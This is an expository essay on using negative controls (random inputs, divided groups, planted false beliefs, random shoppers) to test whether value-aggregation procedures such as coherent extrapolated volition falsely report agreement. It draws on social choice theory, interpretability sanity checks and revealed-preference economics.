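A control input is data that cannot contain the shared values the procedure is meant to find. The tester substitutes it for the 500 comments and keeps everything else the same, including the prompts, both models and the 80% stopping rule. If the process still produces a statement with 80% approval, the residents' values can't be the reason, because the models never received the residents' comments. The stopping rule would be an obvious possible cause, since a model that can redraft indefinitely may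 water a statement down until nobody would object to it.

A control question asks the same residents about a different topic, one on which they share no answer. The city sends the same invitation and form, holds the same meetings and runs the same models. A report of 80% approval would again be false convergence, but the meetings, as well as the models, could now have caused it.

Both conditions for a valid control apply here. The control must contain no shared answer, and it must be open to the same faults that could create false agreement in the real case. With a control input, the tester can be fairly sure of the first condition because she made the data herself. The second is harder to meet. A page of random letters contains no shared values, but a model that rejects it may still smooth over disagreements between real comments. If she writes lifelike comments instead, the same faults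 can affect them, but she risks including values that most people hold.

A control question has the opposite difficulty. The people, the form and the social pressure are real, but the tester didn't choose the residents' opinions and so needs evidence that the residents don't agree.

The two designs also expose different faults:

| Source of false convergence | Control input | Control question |
|---|---|---|
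| The summary leaves out disagreement | Yes | Yes |
| The process runs until it reports agreement | Yes | Yes |
| The language model has a default view on parks | Yes, if the input is about parks | No |
| Residents copy one another or agree out of politeness | No | Yes |
| The question about parks steers people to one answer | No | Only if the new question steers them in the same way |

Some errors escape both. If the city invited only dog owners, they might really agree, and the procedure would report this correctly, but it would be a mistake to call their agreement the view of the city.

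Few controls will reproduce every fault at full strength. *Negative controls and how to use them* recommends deciding in advance whether the control must share every source of bias or only the main ones, and whether each bias must have the same size or only the same direction. In the parks example, a tester might decide that her control input has to preserve the stopping rule and the model's default views, and accept that it cannot test for politeness.

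Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks already run tests much like control inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions shown. A neural network with random weights can serve as a similar control, because it has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used such networks to test sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into "features" that researchers hope to recognise as concepts. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which words had activated it. In the largest model they tested, features from randomised networks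 scored about as well as features from the trained one. The score fell almost to chance when they fed the trained network fresh random noise in place of each word, so the scoring method can return a null result. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers used the features to edit the network's behaviour.

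Heap and colleagues point out, however, that a randomised network can preserve patterns in the text it receives, so the autoencoders may have described those patterns correctly. The noise removed the patterns too, which is probably why the score collapsed. Control comments about parks raise the same problem. They may share no priority but all mention trees, and then the summary "residents mention trees" would be accurate. The tester has to specify which kind of agreement she removed and count only reports of that kind of agreement as errors.

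### Ways of reporting no answer

To pass a negative control, a procedure must abstain, meaning that it returns an explicit "no answer" result. It must also find agreement in a positive control under the same settings.

Abstention can take several forms, and each has a counterfeit:

| Form | Example | When it does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Playgrounds and meadows come out level | The program breaks the tie and prints one winner |
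| Wide range | Between 15% and 85% of residents would approve | The report gives only the midpoint, 50% |
| Several answers | Three incompatible statements fit the comments equally well | The city publishes one of them |
| Refusal | "No shared priority found" | The model refused because of a content filter |
| Answers that change with the starting point | Ten first drafts lead to ten different final statements | The city runs the process once |

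The last form is easy to miss because each run looks like a success on its own. If the city starts from one draft, it gets one confident statement. It has to start again from other drafts to discover that the comments didn't determine the result. The variation counts as abstention only if the procedure includes those repeated runs and reports that they disagree. The procedure fails if the tester has to discover the disagreement herself.

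*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that when several incompatible explanations of a neural network fit equally well, researchers should report the whole set instead of "one arbitrary member of it". The paper calls correcting dead-salmon results directly "a low bar", because a method can pass a test on random networks and still choose arbitrarily among explanations of a trained network. Likewise, a value procedure could abstain on every control input but, when real comments support three different statements, publish whichever it reached first.

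A tester should also allow for chance agreement. If three people each pick one of three options at random, all three will pick the same one in one run out of nine on average, and a procedure that reports unanimity in those runs is correct. The tester therefore needs to decide in advance how often the procedure may report agreement on the controls, and the limit should be higher for small groups than for large ones.

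### No agreement, or not the same agreement

Requiring a process to find nothing in a control input can be too strict. Suppose the city's process turns the real comments into the statement "Parks should be safe, quiet and open to everyone". Given a control input, it might abstain, produce a different statement or produce the same one.

If the model produces the same statement without the residents' answers, the statement is not evidence of what they want. It could still be true, since residents may well want safe, quiet parks, and the model may have learned from its training data that people usually do.

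If the control input leads to a different statement, say "Parks should be wild and free of buildings", the data had some influence on the content. The city then has some reason to think that the idea of safe, quiet parks came from the comments. But it can't conclude that its residents agree, because the process also produced a statement of agreement from data that contained none.

There are thus two demands a tester could make:

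- **Do not converge at all.** The procedure must abstain on the control.
- **Do not converge on the same answer.** The procedure may return an answer, but it must not be the one it gave for the real data.

The weaker demand is enough when people want only a decision. An election has to produce a winner even if the voters disagree about everything, and nobody needs to claim that the winner reflects a shared wish. But the city claimed that its residents agreed, so its procedure has to meet the stricter demand. So does coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), because the AI's permission to act depends on agreement.

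The number of matching answers must also be compared with chance. A procedure that chooses among three options will match its real answer in about a third of control runs even if it is equally likely to pick each one. Seven matches in 20 runs would be unremarkable, but 19 would suggest a default answer. A match between written statements can be stronger evidence because so many statements are possible, but only if the statements are specific, since one like "Residents value their parks" would match almost anything.

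### When CEV should give up

Yudkowsky defined terms for cases where CEV has no clear answer. "Spread" means that a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable. For example, your wish has spread if there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute. "Muddle" means that the wishes contradict themselves, as when you would refuse a banana if you had one and complain if you didn't. He called these measures, along with distance, "ad hoc" and expected to replace them.

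He defines coherence as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle on the point in question and no strong disagreement. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted coherence to be easier to block than to create.

Under CEV, the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our future selves, extrapolated very far, would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake today, but it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. A tester of CEV should therefore count vetoes separately from positive instructions. Errors can more easily produce vetoes because the standard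 for them is lower, and a procedure could pass every check on positive instructions while producing prohibitions that nobody wants.

When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI leaves the question open and "does not guess". It calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way. If humanity's wishes as a whole are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt "must fail visibly and safely". Where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI should keep their options open.

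Yudkowsky also describes a result that might be good enough to act on. In his example, the AI has not modelled anyone perfectly but is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing with some proposition. A range from 20% to 80% would count as abstention. He gives no threshold between the two, and concedes that enough spread "kills CEV as a solution".

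Within two days of writing this, he came to doubt part of it. He worried that if every large change needed such broad agreement, people might never manage to replace the programmers' first design with a better one, so he made the rules on coherence and influence optional parts of that design. He still aimed for any failure to be visible, and elsewhere in the essay he expects that an AI unable to predict human moral judgments would fail "early, visibly, and harmlessly". This is a problem for a tester, who knows what CEV should do when it finds no answer but not how much agreement counts as an answer.

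Arbital later distinguished local from general failures of coherence. If extrapolated wishes don't cohere in some areas, the AI should leave those areas alone. If they cohere nowhere, the designers have probably chosen "a silly way to construe an extrapolated volition" and should think again.

This advice is reasonable, but it tempts designers who see no coherence to keep changing the definition and rerunning it until something coheres. If each definition has an independent 5% chance of showing coherence where none exists, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts does so is 46%. Arbital warns against making 12 attempts because the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts for programmers who reject one result and try another design. With three attempts, the chance falls to 14%.

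A negative control offers some protection that a limit on attempts does not, because the designers can test each new definition on material without shared values as well as on real people. If both count as coherent, the definition has become too easy to satisfy. The definition is more credible if only the real people do, though the designers could also tune a definition until it passed the control.

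### Rules that always return a ranking

Many aggregation rules cannot abstain because of conditions that economists deliberately placed on them. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow set out conditions for a good method of turning individual rankings into a collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states them in their modern form. Unrestricted domain requires the method to accept every possible combination of individual rankings. Social ordering requires the result to be a ranking of all the options, which may include ties but no cycles. Together, these two conditions require the method to return a ranking for every combination of individual rankings.

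Even a small election can produce many such sets. One voter can rank three options in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three voters can produce 13³, or 2,197, combinations. A method that meets both conditions must rank the options for every combination, including those in which the voters agree on nothing.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method can meet these two conditions while also following unanimous preferences, comparing any two options without regard to the rest, and having no dictator. Methods that break one of the last three conditions, as most familiar voting systems do, still have to rank everything, so abstention is a problem for them too.

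Arrow required unrestricted domain because a society chooses its method before it knows what people want, so the method must handle any combination of preferences. This is also a good reason to run negative controls, since someone who doesn't yet know what people want doesn't know whether they agree.

A method could satisfy both conditions and still express "no agreement" as a tie between all the options. But a tie usually means that the options are equally good, which is a finding. *Arrovian juntas*, a paper on collective rankings, calls indifference and incomparability "very different concepts", since two options are incomparable when the available information doesn't settle how they compare.

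The difference affects the logic as well as the label. Take two residents from the town with the budget surplus:

- Ana prefers the tax rebate to the bus route, and the bus route to longer library hours.
- Ben prefers library hours to the rebate, and the rebate to the bus route.

Both prefer the rebate to the bus but disagree about how the library compares with either. If the town declares a tie wherever they disagree, the library ties with both the rebate and the bus. The result is not a ranking, because two options that tie with a third in a ranking must also tie with each other, and here the rebate beats the bus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls this method the Pareto extension rule. It also reports a theorem by Allan Gibbard about methods that allow ties like these and keep Arrow's other requirements. Under any such method, some group of people can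 decide any comparison when they are unanimous, and each of them can veto a strict preference; under the Pareto extension rule, that group is everyone.

The town could instead use a partial order, ranking the rebate above the bus and leaving the library unranked, which represents the disagreement more accurately. *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* argues that a complete ranking is too restrictive for a group, using the example of a couple with conflicting opinions who neither jointly prefer one option nor are indifferent between the two. For the same reason, *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) considers it prudent to model a committee's preferences as incomplete.

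*Graph Aggregation* (2016) notes that Arrow's theorem does not apply to incomplete rankings in general, but it describes a version by Pini and colleagues that applies to incomplete rankings with a top or bottom option. So a town that leaves most options unranked still faces Arrow's problem if it names a best one.

Unanimity is also very demanding. Suppose all 1,000 residents of a village prefer the rebate to the bus, but each has a 1% chance of filling in the form wrongly. The chance that all 1,000 forms show the preference is about one in 23,000. A rule that ranks options only when everyone agrees would easily pass a negative control but nearly always fail this positive one. The village could require 95% agreement instead, but then the rule might produce cycles, and the village would have to justify the figure.

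**Restricted inputs.** A procedure could also give up unrestricted domain and accept only votes with a certain structure. The best-known structure is single-peakedness, where the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Majority voting then never produces a cycle, but voters can still disagree about which option is best. If three people want tax rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the 20% rate beats each of the others by two votes to one, though it was only one person's first choice. A procedure that treated single-peaked votes as a sign of shared values would wrongly report convergence here.

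**A separate test of agreement.** The simplest solution is to let the voting rule choose and use a separate calculation to check whether the voters agree. In the budget example, this could mean taking every pair of the nine residents and every pair of policies, and counting how often the two residents put the policies in the same order. They do so in 50 of 108 comparisons, or 46%. Two people who ranked the policies at random would match half the time, so these residents agree slightly less than chance would predict. The town can still adopt the bus route, which beats each alternative in a head-to-head vote, but it shouldn't announce the route as a shared priority.

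Arbital gives an everyday example of this separation. Two people ask you for juice, but you can carry only one kind, and there is no kind they both like. You can still help them, without pretending that they agree, by flipping a coin to decide who gets their way and bringing a kind that person likes and the other doesn't mind.

The agreement test has to use what people originally said. The city's 80% approval was measured after the model had redrafted the statement to raise approval. Measuring agreement in the "core" criteria of OpenAI's CoVal project would have had the same problem, because the team had selected those criteria for compatibility. Testing the original comments or ballots avoids this, though residents who were being polite when they wrote them can still appear to agree.

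## Which inputs should produce no convergence

To run a negative control, a tester needs an input that she is confident contains no shared answer. She could use something without preferences, such as a series of dice rolls. She could mix people or creatures whose preferences conflict. Or she could take people who disagree and give them a bad reason to agree, such as a false rumour. All three options face serious objections, some of which limit what she can conclude from a failed control.

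### Inputs without preferences

Random answers are the simplest control input. If a computer fills in 500 forms about the city's parks at random, the forms contain no information about what anyone wants. Bored people who click at random are almost as good, because the procedure uses only their answers, which don't reflect their preferences.

Yudkowsky's potted plant is a harder test than the dice because its responses can be consistent. Suppose a decoder counts a leaf moving west as a yes and a leaf moving east as a no, and someone asks the plant 100 questions while a steady wind blows from the east. The decoder will record 100 yeses. A procedure that treats consistency as the mark of a real preference would correctly reject the dice but wrongly accept the plant.

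Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes an even more consistent input. Dennett holds that something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, a strategy he calls the intentional stance. He then considers the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. But if this correct prediction makes the lectern an agent, then everything is one. Dennett answers that the description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and he chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

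It is possible to do the same with a person. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behaviour into a goal and a "planner", which is whatever turns the goal into action, including all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the action. Suppose Clara can have tea or coffee each morning and always takes tea. At least three explanations fit:

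| Clara's goal | Her way of choosing | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers tea | She picks what she likes most | Tea |
| She prefers coffee | She picks what she likes least | Tea |
| She doesn't care | She takes tea out of habit | Tea |

Clara has three possible goals: tea, coffee or neither in particular. A planner specifies whether she takes tea or coffee under each goal, so there are 2³, or eight, possible planners and 24 combinations of goal and planner. Seeing her take tea rules out 12 of these, but it reduces the combinations for each goal equally, from eight to four, so the observer has learned nothing about her goal. The observer has to assume something about how Clara chooses before the tea becomes evidence of what she wants.

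Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if an observer knows what a person would do in every situation, any goal is still compatible with that behaviour. More observation therefore would not identify the person's goal.

Picking the least liked drink is a strange way to choose, but the paper also gives an example in which both explanations are sensible. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. If she wants money, she has reasoned that four tens are unlikely. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she has taken his confidence as a sign that he holds them. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would probably show which goal she has, but only because we make many assumptions when we interpret other people's behavior.

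Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out reversed goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so "Clara prefers coffee and picks what she likes least" is about as simple as the ordinary account. They also conjecture that the simplest explanations of human behaviour are empty ones, such as "she wants nothing and does what she does". A sensible account would have to include a lot of detail about human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This conjecture may be wrong, since a very long account can still be the shortest one that generates the behaviour, but the result about reversed goals does not depend on it.

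A method that returns a goal for every input would return one for Clara, the plant and the lectern, so getting a goal from it is not evidence that the input has one. Which goal it returns can be informative, but only if the method's assumptions about the planner are right. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and say that no amount of observation can supply them. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

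A plant is a difficult control to interpret because using it assumes that plants have no preferences. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats a description in terms of goals as an optional perspective that an observer can take, not as a property of the system. If that is right, a decoder that attributes goals to a plant has not obviously made a mistake. Dennett argues that anyone can take the intentional stance, but whether it predicts anything is an objective fact. It predicts nothing about dice. Plants are a less clear case because Dennett thinks the stance works on them to some extent. For example, he suggests planting apple varieties that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring" where spring storms come late.

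A tester can avoid most of this problem by using leaves that move in the wind rather than leaves that grow towards a window. She can also point out that a value procedure needs more than a useful prediction. The post *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes Dennett's aim of predicting behaviour from the aim of finding out what people prefer in order to satisfy it. A gardener may predict a plant's behaviour well by saying that it wants light, but that doesn't mean the plant has a view on how the city should spend its parks budget.

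Some methods can return "no goal". *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal, with more or less skill, than by assuming that it chooses at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can move towards or away from a piece of cheese. It scores 0.69 if it always moves towards the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and 0 if it moves at random. The score is also 0 for any goal that the system's choices cannot affect. The lectern would score 0 as well, because it has only one option.

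A windblown leaf that always moves downwind gets the full 0.69 for the "goal" of moving downwind, because the score measures regularity, and regular behaviour need not involve wanting anything. Passing a control made of random answers is therefore weak evidence that a method can recognise an absence of preferences. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes an older method by Orseau and colleagues that estimates the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device". A verdict of "device" would be a form of abstention, but Orseau's group tested the method only in small simulated grids.

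### Preferences that conflict

A procedure could find no convergence in dice or leaves, which have no preferences, and still report false agreement among people who disagree. Testing for this requires real or at least realistic preferences that diverge.

Pizza toppings are a risky control because wiser people might agree on them. People also already agree to some extent, since nobody wants poisoned pizza. Arbital makes this point about a person with circular preferences, who would choose onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. Behavioural economists can produce such preferences by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality.

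Refusing to deal with someone because his preferences among three pizza toppings are inconsistent would be unhelpful. Arbital suggests several ways to help him, such as offering all three toppings at once to see which he takes, or letting him choose and making sure that the pizza is safe. The test should therefore expect non-convergence only on which topping is best. The procedure may well find an answer to "Should the pizza be poisoned?", and counting that answer as false convergence would penalise a good procedure.

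The tester has more control if she builds a divided population herself. For the city's parks, she could write 250 comments from people who want floodlights on all night for sport and 250 from people who want complete darkness for stargazing. The two sides' preferences also need to be equally strong and clear, because coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) takes strength and clarity into account. If the stargazers are passionate and the athletes lukewarm, choosing darkness might be correct.

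She also has to decide how to treat compromises. A procedure might propose dim lights until nine o'clock, and real residents might accept this as a fair settlement while still wanting different things. To rule this out, she can write comments in which both sides reject dim lighting in advance. She cannot easily rule out vaguer statements such as "Residents want parks they can enjoy at night", which is true of both groups. As with any control input, she has to specify beforehand that the question is about lighting.

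A divided group can mislead a method in two ways. Suppose one mouse always moves towards the cheese and another always moves away from it. MacDermott and colleagues give the same score for pursuing a goal as for opposing it, so each mouse scores 0.69. Someone who averaged the two scores might conclude that the pair was strongly committed to a common goal. Pooling their moves instead would give a score of 0, because half go each way. That score correctly shows that the mice don't share a goal, but two mice moving at random would also score 0. Likewise, a city that sees only pooled totals can't tell deadlocked residents from indifferent ones, and it would probably want to treat them differently.

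A divided population works well for testing aggregation, because the tester knows what each side said, but it is less reliable for testing extrapolation. Athletes who want floodlights, for example, might change their minds once they learned how the lights affect bats, and a procedure that predicted this should not fail the test. For extrapolation, the tester needs a disagreement that more knowledge would not remove.

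Imaginary aliens can provide inputs that should produce no convergence. Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species that cares only about making heaps of pebbles of the correct size, such as 23 or 29. The Pebblesorters once fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. They have never managed to state the rule, but a reader can work out that a heap is correct if it has a prime number of pebbles, and that 1,957 is 103 times 19.

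The Pebblesorters alone would be closer to a positive control than a negative one. They disagree about large heaps, but with more knowledge they would all accept the same answers, so a good extrapolation should converge. They are also unusually convenient because the tester can check the result with arithmetic. To get a case without convergence, she has to mix them with humans, who don't care how many pebbles are in a heap.

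A mixed group of humans and Pebblesorters would still agree about some things. One reader of the story commented that an intelligent AI would easily see that the heaps were about prime numbers. Extrapolated humans would see this too, and could then say which heaps the Pebblesorters would call correct. But this is agreement about a fact, and a procedure would be wrong to report it as a shared value. Both species might also want food and peace, though the Pebblesorters would want them only so they could sort more pebbles. The procedure should find no agreement on what is worth pursuing for its own sake.

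A group of humans and ichneumonid wasps should not agree on how to treat caterpillars. Many of these wasps lay their eggs in or on living caterpillars, which the larvae then eat. One of Arbital's reasons for not including every intelligent being in the universe in CEV is that many of them might have extrapolated wishes as alien as the wasps'.

It is unclear what extrapolating a wasp would mean, though. A wasp that "knew more" and "thought longer" would need a mind capable of this, and the procedure would have to supply nearly all of it. Yudkowsky has a similar worry about infants, since the idea that they will grow into ordinary humans comes from their genes and their parents, not from their psychology at six months. If the extrapolated wasp were horrified at the thought of eating caterpillars alive, the horror might have come from whoever designed the additions.

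### Might all reflective minds agree?

The wasp might also be horrified because eating caterpillars alive is wrong and it has worked this out. Moral realists hold that moral questions have answers that do not depend on what anyone thinks. If reflection leads every mind to those answers, sufficiently wise Pebblesorters would lose interest in pebbles, and a procedure that reported convergence between them and humans would be correct. The tester can count that result as an error only by assuming that such convergence is impossible, which is the point in dispute.

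The pebble story is partly a satire of this view. The Pebblesorters are sure that any superintelligent AI would see which heaps are correct, so they build one without worrying about its goals. But a realist can reply that morality is not like pebble sorting, and the story contains no argument that it is.

Yudkowsky also left the question open when he designed CEV. He thought it unlikely that any chain of moral reasoning would persuade every open-minded human, but if one existed, extrapolated humans would follow it and CEV would act on the result. A tester who treated every unexpected agreement as a fault would therefore be ruling out an outcome that CEV allows.

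The objection depends on the claims that moral questions have objective answers and that reflection leads every mind to them. A person can accept the first claim without the second. Another reader of the pebble story wrote that morality might have an objective basis but that he had never believed every mind could find it. Someone with this view can accept the control, since Pebblesorters might reflect forever and still miss the truth.

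Even if both claims are true, a tester can still use the mixed group to find several faults, for example by running the procedure with its extrapolation step switched off. Realists don't think humans and Pebblesorters agree before reflecting, so any agreement the procedure reports in that run is false on everyone's view.

A tester can also compare the mixed group's result with the potted plant's. A moral realist expects reasoning to lead minds to the truth, but has no reason to expect this of the plant's leaves moving in the wind. If the procedure derives the same moral code from the leaves as from the group, the code came from the procedure, however good the code is.

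If the procedure records its steps, a tester can look for what changed the Pebblesorters' minds. On the realist's account, some fact or argument should have caused the change, and removing it should make the change disappear. If the Pebblesorters give up pebbles even when the extrapolation gives them nothing new to think about, something other than reflection is responsible.

Finally, the tester can use questions of taste, where the objection is much weaker because few realists believe in a moral truth about pizza toppings. None of this can show that an agreement is false if the group seems to have reached it through real reflection. The tester should report such an agreement as an error only on the assumption that some reflective minds would still disagree.

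### Agreement that somebody planted

The tester doesn't need to settle this dispute if she causes the agreement herself. She gives people who disagree the same bad reason to agree, then checks whether the procedure detects that their agreement depends on that reason.

Suppose 500 residents are evenly split over whether to fence the pond in a park. A tester falsely tells all of them that the water is poisonous, and 95% now want a fence. A city vote would accurately report 95% support, but an extrapolation should correct the false belief and restore the original split.

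To test whether the procedure can abstain, the tester needs a question that divides people even when they know the facts, and she should measure that division before she plants any false beliefs. A false belief alone is not enough. If 500 people want a diamond that is in box B, and the tester tells them all it is in box A, they will all ask for box A. A good extrapolation will correct the mistake, and all 500 will then agree on box B. This is a useful test, but the expected result is a different agreement, not an abstention.

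A vote does not have to remove planted agreement, because it is meant to record what people choose. If officials discarded votes that rested on false beliefs, they would have to decide which beliefs were false and would be tempted to find most of them among their opponents' beliefs. Yudkowsky says that people should not extrapolate one another's wishes very far. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that should settle the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. The vote on the pond would mislead people only if the city presented the result as what informed residents want.

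Slogans and leading questions are harder to undo than false facts, because there may be no single belief to correct. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changes as trivial as question order can affect how people assess their own values, and an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The participants had different digits, so the numbers pushed their prices apart. Showing everyone the same number would presumably bring the prices closer together, which could look like a consensus on what the goods were worth. A tester could expose this by repeating the exercise with a different number. A good extrapolation should give the same answer both times, or give no answer.

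The Pebblesorters' history includes a planted agreement. Three thousand years ago, their Great Leader Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. As his followers lost power over the centuries, educated Pebblesorters began to suspect that 91 was wrong, and eventually they scattered every heap of that size. By the Pebblesorters' own standard, a correct heap has a prime number of pebbles, and 91 is 7 times 13. An extrapolation of Biko's followers that still endorsed 91 would have preserved his authority and missed what they cared about.

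People may object that all agreement is planted in some sense. Everyone gets their values from parents, schools, friends and advertising, and it is not obvious why a slogan planted by a tester should count for less than a value taught by a teacher. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a version of this problem in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product and concludes that they like it. The advertisements may have given people a new preference, or they may have overridden the preferences people already had. As with Clara's tea, behaviour alone does not show which explanation is right.

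The best controls plant only influences that people would reject if they knew about them. False facts usually qualify and misleading questions often do, but slogans are doubtful, because people may think one over and decide they like it. The tester can check by telling some participants exactly what she did. If they return to their earlier opinions, the agreement she produced was a good control. If they keep the new opinion, it may now be their own, and she should not expect an extrapolation to remove it.

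Some people defend a false belief even after being corrected. Yudkowsky imagines a Fred who refuses to consider that a diamond might be in box B, but who would be indignant to find box A empty. He calls this Fred's volition muddled. Given a population of such Freds, an aggregation procedure should probably abstain, even though everyone else can see where the diamond is.

CEV may be particularly vulnerable here because it is supposed to model how people would develop together, and a slogan could spread through their imagined conversations as it does through real ones. Yudkowsky says that CEV may judge some social influences not worth extrapolating, but he doesn't explain how it would identify them. Planting a slogan would test whether CEV can identify such an influence.

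Planted errors only approximate the errors that people already share. A tester could plant an error by misreporting what the rest of the group thinks, for example, but many people believe without any prompting that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads. An extrapolation that removes a planted error might leave the belief about coins in place, because nobody has identified it as an error to remove.

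The table below lists the main candidates. The expected results apply only to the specific question the tester asks, and the last row is the only one where a simple vote can correctly show agreement.

| Input | Expected result | Bias exposed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | No shared preference | The procedure always returns an answer | It is easy to pass and says little about real disagreement |
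| Windblown leaves or a lectern | No preference at all | The procedure mistakes regular behaviour for a goal | Whether something has goals may depend on the observer |
| Pizza toppings | No best topping, though agreement on safety is fine | The procedure turns varied tastes into one answer | Wiser people might agree after all |
| Two equal groups with opposed values | No shared answer on the disputed question | The summary hides conflict or presents a compromise as a shared wish | The groups may differ in strength, or change their minds with more knowledge |
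| Humans mixed with Pebblesorters or wasps | No agreement on what is worth pursuing for its own sake | The extrapolation adds its designers' values | All reflective minds might agree |
| A divided group given the same false fact, slogan or leading question | An extrapolation restores the division | The extrapolation preserves errors and outside influence | Some planted opinions may become people's own |

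## Random choosers as a control for choice data

Economists have used random choices as a control since the 1980s. They already had a precise test of whether a person's purchases could come from one stable set of preferences, but a pass was hard to interpret until they ran the same test on simulated shoppers who bought at random.

### Two shopping trips

Economists use revealed preference theory to infer what people want from what they buy. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, they conclude that she likes it at least as much as the other. If the other basket was also cheaper, they conclude that she strictly prefers the one she bought.

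Dean and Martin (2011), in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, give an example in which these conclusions clash. A shopper has $10 to spend on each of two trips. The goods here are apples and pears:

| Trip | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What she buys | Cost of the other trip's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $2 | 1 apple, 4 pears | $8 |
| 2 | $3 | $1 | 3 apples, 1 pear | $7 |

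On each trip she could have bought the other basket and had money left over, so she seems to prefer each basket to the other. No single ranking of baskets fits both purchases. Oddly, she bought more of each fruit when it was more expensive, which is why the purchases conflict.

The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this one, including those that arise through a chain of purchases. If a shopper's choices show, directly or through a chain, that basket A is at least as good to her as basket B, GARP requires that A did not cost less than B when she bought B. Economists use this condition because of Afriat's theorem, which Crawford and De Rock (2013) set out in *Empirical Revealed Preference*. Under the theorem, purchases satisfy GARP exactly when someone could score every basket so that the shopper always bought the highest-scoring one she could afford.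 A pass therefore shows only that stable preferences could explain her purchases.

A shopper without preferences could easily satisfy GARP on these two trips. Suppose she spends a random share of her $10 on apples each time and the rest on pears, and can buy fractions of a fruit. She violates GARP only if she spends less than half on apples on trip 1 and more than three quarters on trip 2. The chance of this is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, so 87.5% of random shoppers would satisfy GARP.

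### Becker's random shoppers

Economists normally derive the law of demand (people buy less of something when its price rises) by assuming that shoppers are rational. Gary Becker showed in 1962 that the law doesn't need this assumption. Suppose 1,000 shoppers each have $10 and spend a random share of it on apples, regardless of the price. They spend about $5 each on average, which buys five apples at $1 but only two and a half at $2.

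Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and the Becker Irrationality Argument*, explains that Becker also considered shoppers who try to keep buying what they bought before out of habit. When apples become more expensive, those who used to buy a lot of them can no longer afford to, so demand falls in this case too. The blog Fresh Economic Thinking quotes Becker's conclusion that downward-sloping demand comes from "a general principle which includes a wide class of irrational behavior".

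This reassured economists, because their predictions could hold even if people were irrational. It also means that a demand curve is poor evidence that shoppers know what they want. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six later experiments in which researchers tested whether rational choice explained the data better than Becker's random shopper did.

### What a pass rate is worth

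Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, used random shoppers to measure how demanding a GARP test is. The researcher takes the budgets that real people faced, simulates many shoppers who choose at random from them, and calculates the share who violate GARP. This share is the power of the test. It is 12.5% for the two trips above and 99.9% for the budgets in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), a study of a language model's choices.

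The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a measure that combines power with the pass rate. It is r − a, where r is the share of real people who pass and a is the share of all possible behaviour that would pass, which is also the pass rate of uniformly random choosers. If 90% of people pass the two-trip test, it scores 0.90 − 0.875, or 0.025. A test that 60% of people and 5% of random choosers pass scores 0.55, so its lower pass rate is much better evidence of stable preferences.

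Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied this measure to a panel of household purchases. They warn that passing the test may be a success for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes", and report that distinguishing between the two can radically change conclusions about the theory.

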